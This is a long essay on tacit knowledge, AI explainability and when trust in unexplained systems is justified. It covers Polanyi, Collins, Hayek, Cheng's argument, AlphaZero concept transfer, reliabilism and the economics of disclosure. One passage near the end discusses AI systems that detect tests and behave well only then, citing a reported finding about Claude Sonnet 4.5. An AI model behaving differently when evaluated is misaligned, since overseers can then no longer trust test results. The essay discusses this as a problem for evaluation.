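Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. We attend to a face and rely on the eyes, lips and chin to recognise it. Because we know these parts only by what they contribute to the whole, we may be unable to identify them. Attending to what we rely on can even spoil a performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and can no longer play.

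A written rule may not help either. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives one for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist who is tilting by an angle a at speed v should steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to

v² / a

A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle must follow a curve with four times the radius. The rule is short, but nobody learns to cycle by memorising it. Polanyi thought that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. For example, someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to connect its words to the pedals.

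Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words, and that the pupil has to discover the rest by their own effort. Medical students, for example, struggle for weeks before they can make out the shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

These examples show that the person with the skill can't describe it, but somebody else might be able to. In an experiment that Polanyi cites, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shocks but could not say which syllables preceded them. The psychologists could, because they had chosen the syllables. Polanyi accepts that outsiders can also identify some of the movements in a physical skill, but he thinks such studies are always incomplete because the pupil still has to find the knack of coordinating the movements.

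Researchers study a network from the outside and can record all its activations without disturbing it, whereas pianists who focus on their own playing disrupt it. Cacciatori, Fenoglio and Kazim (2023), in *Living with Opaque Technologies*, nevertheless apply Polanyi's idea to AI. They describe the distributed processes inside a network as "mechanistic tacit knowledge" and suggest that some opacity is inherent. They also call these processes unobservable, which is true for users of a commercial chatbot but not for someone who has the weights.

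### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 2010 that "tacit knowledge" covers three things. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises which of them he thought could become explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated at any time, and is unstated only because of how people deal with one another. A specialist may keep a detail secret, for example, or not realise that a newcomer needs it.

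Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in cycling. Collins thought that the physics of cycling can be explained in principle, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use it while riding. A machine can, and Cacciatori and colleagues mention a robot that rides a bicycle using an algorithm its engineers wrote.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Cycling in traffic requires some, because a cyclist has to know what local drivers will expect and tolerate. Collins did not think anyone could make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. Language models have learned a good deal of it from text, such as when a remark would be rude, without their developers having to state it. So far, this is consistent with Collins's view that nobody can write it down, though he might be surprised by how much of it a machine can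 use.

### Hayek on knowledge that nobody can collect

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which ships would otherwise sail half-empty. These facts are scattered among many people, and a central planner could not collect them all, partly because the people who know them have never put them into words. Prices let people coordinate without having to explain what they know. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

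Hayek later concluded that for very complex orders, we can often explain only the principle and not the details. One of his examples was natural selection, which explains how new species arise but doesn't let biologists predict which ones will.

Gradient descent similarly explains in principle why a trained network's weights end up at values that make the average error low, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused a particular applicant. Hayek's argument for modest expectations about detailed explanations is weaker for networks than for economies, however, because his planner lacks the facts, whereas a developer has every weight in one file and the difficulty is in following them.

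### Autor's paradox and learning from examples

Programmers traditionally had to spell out every step of a task, which is hard when people understand the task only tacitly. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this problem "Polanyi's paradox". His examples of such tasks include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, and writing a persuasive paragraph. Because of this problem, computers took over bookkeeping long before they could do things that almost everyone finds easier. Expert systems such as MYCIN had the same limitation, because specialists had to supply the rules.

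Learning from examples avoids the problem because developers only have to supply the right answers. To train a network to identify birds, they label photographs with the species and don't have to explain what makes a sparrow look like a sparrow. In 2014 Autor still found the results of machine learning inconsistent, but networks now identify birds and write persuasive paragraphs. The paradox remains, though, because people who couldn't state the rules before training usually can't read them in the network's weights afterwards either.

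This tradeoff is reasonable when people have no rules to offer. In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati objected that AI researchers were accepting it even when they did have rules. He had heard that companies were converting their standard procedures into training data so that a system could learn the procedures back. Researchers had also trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when they could have given it the puzzle's simple rules. He compares this to joining a company, refusing to read its procedures, and trying to work them out by watching colleagues. A new employee might learn how the company really works that way, but very inefficiently.

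Kambhampati also thinks it makes systems harder to question and correct. For example, surgical ink next to harmless moles easily misled an approved AI system for detecting melanoma. If the system had been able to accept instructions, a doctor could have told it to ignore the ink.

Kambhampati's objection is strong for rules such as a legal ban on lending to children. A network trained on a lender's past decisions might follow the rule only most of the time, while one line of ordinary code would follow it every time and anyone could check it. Part of the objection no longer applies to language models, because people can give them rules in plain words. But developers usually can't guarantee that a model will follow those rules, and Kambhampati describes combining learning with explicit knowledge in a principled way as an unsolved problem.

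### An argument that the valuable part is unexplainable

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the failure of expert systems to argue that nobody will ever fully explain a language model. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
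3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that expert systems could already do the explainable part of what a language model does, and that people need language models only for the part that can't be explained.

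The evidence that expert systems are weaker comes from their history. In the 1980s they worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. In Cheng's view, they captured only the shallowest layer of what specialists knew.

Cheng argues that this failure comes from the structure of the skill rather than from the number of details an expert takes into account. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Because these quantities vary continuously and depend on one another, Cheng thinks no set of discrete rules, however long, could capture the skill. An apprentice has to practise until insight comes, which Cheng compares to training a network.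 If Cheng is right, faster computers and better records will never make such knowledge explicit.

### Where the argument fails

The history shows only that the rules people obtained by interviewing specialists were weaker than language models, not that all possible rules are. CORELS learned its rules from data, without interviewing judges, and roughly matched the expert-designed COMPAS score. The third premise is true only if "expert system" means any readable set of rules, but the evidence for the fourth covers only systems that people actually built.

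In principle, one could write a set of if-then rules exactly as capable as GPT-3. GPT-3 accepts up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and each possible input would have its own rule, of the form "if the text is this, the probabilities for the next token are these". Anyone could read any one of the rules, but inputs of the full length alone would need 50,000^2,048 of them, a number with more than 9,600 digits. Cheng could rightly reply that nobody can read so many rules, but then the obstacle is volume after all. Cheng even grants that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case that Cook Ding might meet.

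GPT-3's weights, together with a fairly short program, specify its entire computation, which a computer carries out in discrete steps. The knowledge in a network is therefore already written down, but people lack a statement of it that is short enough to read and that they can use.

A short statement can still be hard to use, like the rule for balancing a bicycle. Chuma and colleagues describe a case from mathematics. In July 2026 someone used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. A brief calculation confirms the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao said that it looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote a separate account to make sense of it.

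Continuous, interdependent quantities can also be described briefly. The Earth and the Moon pull on each other, so the motion of each depends at every moment on the position of the other, and Newton's law of gravitation describes this in one line. The discrete symbols in a formula can therefore describe a continuous relation, although Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that inevitably lose information.

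Cheng defines a full explanation as a set of rules, which leaves out other kinds. Researchers gave a causal explanation when they showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku connects Dallas to Austin partly through an internal representation of Texas. There is also a geometric explanation of the small transformer that does clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform. The first explanation covers a single prompt and the second a tiny model, so they don't show that anyone can explain the whole of a large model.

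Cheng also considers whether AI could do the explaining. The argument is that a model could not fully explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. If a larger model explained it, someone would then have to explain the larger model. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove. A program can still contain a complete description of itself, as programs that print their own source code do. People also don't need to understand the system that proposed an explanation if they can test the explanation by experiment.

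Even if all the premises were true, they would show only that the rules leave out some of a model's capabilities, not that those capabilities are the valuable ones. Arithmetic is valuable, and people have stated its rules for centuries. Interference weights, the accidental connections between parts of a model, are hard to explain and have no evident value.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. Cheng cites a 2025 theorem to this effect from *The Limits of AI Explainability*, and Rudin makes a similar point about post hoc explanations. The theorem still allows for partial explanations. Cheng accepts that partial, local explanations of causes are possible and useful for safety, which is all that many interpretability researchers now hope for.

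### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn something that a network has learned but nobody has put into words. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not have.

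AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones, and looked for a direction v among the activations that would

minimise the sum of |v_i|, subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ lists the activations at step t of the preferred continuation, and z_t⁻ lists those for an inferior one. The direction v therefore represents something that the preferred continuation has at least as much of at every step. For continuations that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero.

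The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in the relevant positions. This student trained on positions that illustrated the concept and then had to choose moves in new ones. It learned faster from the training positions than from random ones. The researchers also required that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better than games between human grandmasters do. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

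Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each worked on three or four, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never gave them a name or description for any concept.

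| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit these results can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

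The study also had no control group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. A comparison with random positions would help to settle the question, but they made one only for the AI student, not for the grandmasters. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

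Nobody measured how much of the gain was knowledge that the players could state, but some of their written comments on the puzzles are quite explicit. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where the opponent would want to chase it away with a pawn, then moved it to the natural square. Advancing the pawn exposed the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster correctly explained why provoking the pawn was clever. The longer 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, adds that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. Those answers counted as wrong, so the scores may leave out some of what the players had learned to notice.

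Explaining a move is easier than stating the concept that connects it to the moves in other puzzles. The researchers themselves struggled to state these concepts. They described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warned that such labels oversimplify. For the concept behind the bishop move, they calculated that the most strongly related known concepts included gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player could not learn the concept from this partial description.

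The grandmasters seem to have learned much as Polanyi's pupils do, by studying examples and working out what nobody had told them. Cheng also expects practice to succeed where rules fail, so the grandmasters' improvement doesn't refute the claim that such knowledge is hard to put into words. It does suggest that people can acquire some of it. The researchers could not describe the concepts well in English, but they could specify them mathematically, as directions in AlphaZero's activations, and use those directions to choose the puzzles.

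## When trust in an unexplained system is justified

AlphaZero plays chess so well that anyone who only wants to win can copy its moves without learning the concepts behind them. Doctors and loan officers face a similar choice about whether to rely on systems that nobody can explain to them. Good results are a reason to do so, but those results may depend on conditions that no longer hold. People also trust systems for reasons unrelated to results.

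### Warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts a model if they believe it can keep to some contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The contract is whatever the person relies on the model for, such as diagnosing correctly or not discriminating by race. Trust therefore requires having something at stake. For example, a loan officer who relies on a model's credit score is trusting the model, because a wrong score may lead to a default.

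A model is trustworthy if it can keep to the contract, whether or not anyone believes it can. Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. The doctor would trust it just as much if it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the program never fails. The program may well be excellent, since a company with a large budget can pay for both a good model and good design. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

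The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust intrinsic when it comes from insight into a model's reasoning. The person has to understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match their idea of good reasoning. A patient who doesn't know how to diagnose a disease therefore can't have intrinsic trust in even the simplest decision tree. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, much as people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be results on a test set, results in actual use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model.

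Jacovi and colleagues point out that extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation. The test cases have to represent the cases the model will be used on, conditions must not change much afterwards, and the measure has to match the contract. Ideally, only a model able to keep to the contract could pass.

Explanations and track records overlap as sources of trust. Suppose a credit model is right about only half of all applicants, but an explanation shows that it is usually right about people with salaries and usually wrong about the self-employed. A loan officer can then reasonably trust it for salaried applicants. The lender could have learned the same from the model's record by counting errors separately for each group, but only if someone had thought to check employment.

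### Processes that nobody can survey

For many computations, nobody can inspect all the reasoning. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He was writing about scientific simulations, which have far too many steps for any group of people to check. In his view, they push humans away from the centre of science, because people must now evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

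Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) treats the relevant elements as the steps of an argument for the result. It divides "knowing" them into having access to each step and being able to survey them all. A programmer who understands the processor can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". An OpenAI engineer has access to every step of GPT-3's computation but could not survey them all in a lifetime. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is a matter of degree, which fits these cases better than a yes-or-no definition.

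If people had to inspect every step before believing a result, they could believe almost no result of modern computational science. Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, since well-designed software consists of modules that people can check one at a time. Durán and Formanek answer that modules work by hiding details from their users. Newman's objection is even weaker for trained networks, because no engineer designed their internal parts.

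### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that belief in a computer system's output is justified when the process producing it is shown to be reliable. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too. A good cup from a bad machine was luck and is no such sign. More formally,

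if S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified

where S is a person and p is a statement about the results. "Reliable" means that m tends to give true results rather than false ones, not that it never fails.

In Goldman's version, S does not have to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement because without it the theory could not explain why scientists put so much effort into checking their methods. A researcher who relies on a checking method must also be able to give reasons for relying on it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

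Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine with an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors can justifiably believe its results if the system has enough of these indicators of reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares the system's solutions with known ones, and validation compares its output with experimental data.
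- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether differently built models agree, in case a result comes from a quirk of one model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Methods that have worked well elsewhere count in a system's favour, and known mistakes count against it.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but Durán and Jongsma give it more weight in medicine.

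Nobody has worked out how much each indicator should count. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, whether a team of people and AI does better than either would alone. It describes reliability as giving people defeasible reasons (ones that later evidence can overturn) to act on an output.

High accuracy alone does not make a system reliable on this view. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial traits. Its AUC was 0.954, where guessing would score 0.5. When its developers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that a person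 is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about them. He therefore adds indicators for how well a system incorporates scientific knowledge and whether its results survive debate and replication.

That verdict is surely right, but it makes reliabilism more dependent on explanation than it first appears. Experts who reject the network because faces don't reveal criminality don't need to know the details of its reasoning, but they are still comparing that reasoning with their own idea of good reasoning, as in intrinsic trust.

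Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't remove opacity. If a second program uses a heatmap to explain the first, the user has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection is fair for an untested heatmap, but it doesn't apply to a model small enough to read, and researchers can test explanations of larger models by experiment. A reliabilist should welcome these tests, because a program whose explanations keep passing them is a reliable process. Durán and Jongsma suggest counting transparency as a further indicator of reliability.

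### Treatments with unknown mechanisms

Medicine seems to support the reliabilists. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that unexplained decisions are more common in medicine than critics of AI realise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and check it. Erasmus and colleagues cite him for the related point that human decision-makers raise the same problem. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works.

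Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out two differences between aspirin and an algorithm. Aspirin keeps working the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Its mechanism is also a fact of nature, while people decide how an algorithm works and could have built it differently.

Whether to trust an unexplained system depends heavily on what kind of record it has. Medicine accepts a drug with an unknown mechanism after trials that compare patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. A diagnostic network often has only a score on stored images, which shows how often it agrees with the labels but not whether patients do better when doctors use the network. London's argument supports trusting networks that have passed comparable trials.

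### When a good record misleads

Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Many of its patients live near a toxic factory, so in doubtful cases the algorithm correctly treats their postcode as a sign of severe disease. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still does this, and some patients from that postcode have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to notice because nobody can see that a removed tumour would never have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials, not the reliability indicators, can reveal such overtreatment.

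IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although Durán notes reports that IBM exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its output matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. Neither this disagreement nor Watson's American record shows who was right. Durán replies that a system may be reliable only locally. This is consistent with the theory, since reliability always concerns some range of cases, but the hospital still has to find out what that range is.

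Ruling out rare failures by testing takes a very large number of cases. If a system makes no serious error in 1,000 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without an error. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software bugs that its testing had missed. Durán replies that a good reliabilist would have distrusted it anyway, because its error messages were cryptic, its operators had too little training to respond to them, and it had no backup mechanism in case the software failed. This is a good reply, and it suggests a practical remedy for the imaginary chemotherapy system. Engineers could add a few lines of ordinary code that block any dose above a safe maximum, and everyone could understand this safeguard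 without understanding the network.

Different models can also make the same errors. Suppose three models are each wrong about 10% of patients. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about only one patient in a thousand. If they learned the same mistake from the same records, they could all be wrong about the same 10%, and their agreement would not show that they were right. Robustness analysis is supposed to guard against this, and Durán and Formanek accept that the models must differ in structure and not just in their settings. They cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations. Even these shared their starting conditions, so a mistake there would have affected both. Networks trained on the same data are likely to be much more alike. Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. An applicant wrongly refused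 by one lender can usually try another, but that won't help if every lender uses the same model.

The hardest case for reliabilism is a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose one system in ten has a hidden fault. If faulty systems fail a test 95% of the time, a system that passes has only about a 0.6% chance of being faulty. But if faulty systems detect the test and behave well, every system passes, and each still has a 10% chance of being faulty, however often developers repeat the test. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested.

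Durán has an answer in principle, because he defines reliability as a propensity to give true results, not as a track record. A system that behaves well only in tests lacks that propensity, despite its good record. However, people have to infer the propensity from evidence, and the usual evidence, test results, is worthless here. Developers can study behaviour in actual use, where the system is less likely to detect signs of a test, but then any failure affects real people. They can also look inside the system, as Anthropic did. Reliabilists can count the result as one more indicator of reliability, though in this case they can hardly do without it.

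### A precedent in economics

Economists have long argued about whether to trust models that don't describe the world realistically. *3Es for AI* (Kaul, 2022) traces this debate and compares it with the one about AI. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a model's assumptions need not be realistic as long as its predictions succeed. For example, companies don't solve equations to maximise profits, but they may behave as if they did. The economist Paul Samuelson disagreed with Friedman.

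General equilibrium theory derives the prices of all goods from assumptions about rational people and companies. In 1972, Nicholas Kaldor objected that its constructions were becoming more unreal and were "increasingly taken on trust". Gérard Debreu, the theory's leading exponent, called it an explanation of prices, but by "explanation" he meant theorems that follow from precisely stated assumptions.

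Kaul traces how the meaning of "explanation" changed. Naming a cause once meant saying who was responsible. By Adam Smith's time, economists wanted to explain events by general laws, as Newton had. John Stuart Mill then gave up on finding any deeper reason why things happen and treated explanation as fitting facts into wider patterns by deduction. Twentieth-century economists deduced outcomes from mathematical models of rational individuals, and could present almost any outcome, including discrimination, as the result of rational choice.

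The parallel shows that a profession can satisfy a demand for explanation by changing what the word means. A lender could do the same by calling an unreadable deduction from its network's weights an explanation. A refused applicant may also be asking the older question of who is responsible, which no description of the network could answer. Kaul concludes that the problem of explanation in AI is partly about which social and technical arrangements people choose and how they consent to be governed by them.

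The parallel fails in two ways. Kaldor could point to the assumptions he thought were false because economists can read their models, but a critic of a neural network has no such list to attack. People can also test a diagnostic network on thousands of new patients, whereas the economist Andreas Papandreou concluded that data could not refute economic models. Friedman's standard therefore suits networks better than it suits much of economics, as long as someone keeps checking the predictions.

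### Trust where explanation is hard

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people sometimes have to trust because explanation fails. Earlier researchers attributed such failures to misaligned incentives and tacit knowledge, among other things. Truong and colleagues show that explanation can fail even if the explainer is honest, motivated and able to put everything into words.

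They treat an explanation as a path from something the listener already knows to the new idea. The explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, but doesn't know which. If the explainer tries one concept after another, the expected number of attempts before finding a shared one is

N / (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts, finding a shared one takes about 100 attempts if two people share 9 and about 10 if they share 99. Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that they share less than they had thought, so at some point it is rational to give up. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer has to explain a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to a doctor during a consultation. Comparing it to getting second opinions would help, but the engineer may not think of this in time. The formula probably exaggerates the difficulty, because a real engineer can ask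 what the doctor knows instead of guessing.

When a system is hard to explain, people need to trust it more, but the difficulty isn't evidence that they should. If it is hard to explain because it relies on tacit knowledge, a good track record can fill the gap, as it does for an experienced loan officer. The need for trust is just as great when misaligned incentives are the obstacle, but a record supplied by the provider is then worth much less, and the user needs a test that the provider doesn't control. Truong and colleagues also warn that a language model can win trust with easy but false explanations, after which people may ask it for fewer explanations.

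### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of how a decision arose may not justify it. If a network refuses loan applicants because of their race, an accurate account of its circuits explains the refusals and makes them look worse. A lender can also justify refusing someone by citing their debts and a sensible policy, without explaining the network's internal workings.

Zerilli thinks people normally assess decisions by looking at the beliefs and aims behind them. Someone may explain a light sentence by saying that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, and nobody expects an account of what happened in the judge's brain. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms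 of beliefs and aims is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it also fits the system's behaviour. Without that condition, an explanation could justify a policy that the system doesn't follow. For example, a lender might say that its model "wants" applicants to have a safe margin of income over debt, even though the model approves many people without one.

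Durán and Jongsma separate justified belief from justified action. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction, and both put safety first. The algorithm's past accuracy doesn't determine which group is right.

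Some systems' recommendations depend on value judgements that users can't see. Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Its recommendation may reflect a hidden judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can question. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such a system should rank several treatments and that patients should also be told the risks of each. This would help, but the ranking would still depend on what the developers chose to measure.

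### Moving a diagnostic network to a new hospital

Suppose a network looks for a lung disease in X-rays. At the hospital where it was developed, 10% of patients have the disease. The network detects the disease in 90% of those patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. A second hospital, where only 1% of patients have the disease, wants to use the network.

If the network's rates stay the same, the second hospital can calculate what to expect without knowing how the network works. A positive result, which was right two times in three at the first hospital, will be right less than one time in six at the second.

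Now suppose researchers study the mechanism and find that the network relies partly on a mark that the first hospital's portable scanner leaves on images. Staff used this scanner for patients who were too ill to move, so the mark was a good sign of disease. The network relied on the mark for a third of the cases it found. The second hospital has no such scanner, so the network should find only 60% of the cases there. The table assumes that the false alarm rate stays at 5%.

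| Per 10,000 patients | Have the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| Second hospital, if the old rates hold | 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Second hospital, without the scanner mark | 100 | 60 | 40 | 495 | 11% |

The first hospital could not have found the problem from its overall figures, however many patients they covered. Researchers can easily check the explanation by erasing the mark from the old images and running the network again. If a third of the correct diagnoses disappear, the explanation was right, and the hospital knows what to repair.

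Knowing the mechanism can't replace a local test, because researchers have found only part of it. For example, the second hospital's patients might often have scars from tuberculosis, which the network has rarely seen and might mistake for the disease. To find out, the hospital could run the network on 2,000 patients without showing doctors the results, and diagnose all of them by other means. About 20 would have the disease. If the network found 12 of them, its true detection rate would probably lie between 36% and 81%, which is enough to reject the promised 90%. But 20 cases are too few to show whether the network fails for some small group of patients.

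Even an accurate network may not benefit patients, since some of the disease it finds might never have harmed them. To measure any benefit, the hospital would have to show doctors the network's results for a randomly chosen half of the patients and compare how the two halves fare.

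## What disclosure costs, whom it helps and what the law requires

A hospital that has the network and the images can test whether the network relies on a scanner mark. Outsiders need the owner's permission to run the same test, and owners often have reasons to refuse. The person who benefits from an explanation is often not the one who pays for it.

### Who pays and who gains

Developers pay for the work of designing an explanation, such as labelling the concepts for a concept bottleneck model. If a lender has to switch to a readable model that is less accurate, it makes more bad loans and turns away more people who would have repaid. Rudin's evidence suggests the loss of accuracy is often small for data such as income and debt. Publishing a model also lets competitors copy it without paying for the data and experiments behind it. Applicants may also game a published model by improving their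 scores without becoming more likely to repay.

Disclosure mostly benefits people other than those who disclose. Refused applicants can use an explanation to correct a false entry, contest the decision or qualify next time. Explanations also help developers find faults, but much of that benefit may also go to others. For example, patients had the most to gain when Caruana's team noticed the asthma effect.

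A lender bears most of the costs of disclosure and gets only some of the benefits, so it will probably explain less than would be best overall. This is an argument for a legal duty to explain, but it doesn't settle how much lenders should have to reveal.

### Publishing a rule that people can copy

Companies usually justify keeping their algorithms secret by saying that people could otherwise game them. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) give the example of FICO, which keeps its exact credit-scoring formula secret for this reason.

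Suppose 100 people want to borrow. Fifty are good borrowers who would each earn the lender 10, and fifty are bad ones who would each cost it 20. Lending to everyone would lose 500. The lender has found a hidden signal that 40 of the good borrowers and 15 of the bad ones have, and it lends only to people with the signal. The effect of publishing this rule depends on what people do to get the signal.

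| | Loans to good borrowers | Loans to bad borrowers | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is secret | 40 | 15 | 100 |
| Published, and everyone fakes the signal | 50 | 50 | −500 |
| Published, and getting the signal makes the 35 unmarked bad borrowers good | 85 | 15 | 550 |

In the second case, the lender soon stops using the signal. If it has no better signal, it stops lending, and the 40 good borrowers who used to qualify lose their loans because other people copied them. In the third case, publication helps the lender and nearly all the borrowers.

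The difference is whether the signal causes repayment or only accompanies it. People who start paying bills by direct debit to get the signal may stop missing payments. But if the signal is filling in the application on a computer rather than a phone, copying it changes nothing about the borrower. Real cases may fall in between, with only some of the 35 becoming good borrowers. If everyone gets the signal, at least 20 of them must do so for the lender to earn as much as it did from the secret rule.

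People can also change the same input variable in both ways. An applicant who pays off 5,000 of debt is probably a safer borrower, but one who moves the debt into a relative's name is not, and the loan network gives both the same score. Wang and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on this problem, which uses the example of students who can raise an exam score by studying or by cheating.

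Explaining individual decisions reveals less than publishing the whole rule, but it still reveals part of the rule. A refused applicant who learns that an income of 35,000 would have been enough knows one point on the boundary between refusal and approval, and applicants who compare enough refusal letters can work out the rest of the boundary.

### Who gains when a company reveals its signal

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) observe in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* that a designer does worse with a transparent algorithm when users respond strategically. They define the "price of transparency" as the designer's cost with a transparent algorithm divided by the cost with a secret one. Wang and colleagues show that a company may instead profit from transparency, even if everyone can copy its signal almost for free.

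Their model is about hiring. A company pays a fixed salary and wants to hire only talented workers, but it cannot observe talent directly. It can see whether applicants have an education, which makes anyone more productive and is easier for talented people to get. It also uses a signal that correlates with talent but has no effect on productivity. Applicants can't copy this signal while it is secret. Once the company publishes it, everybody copies it, and it no longer helps the company identify talent.

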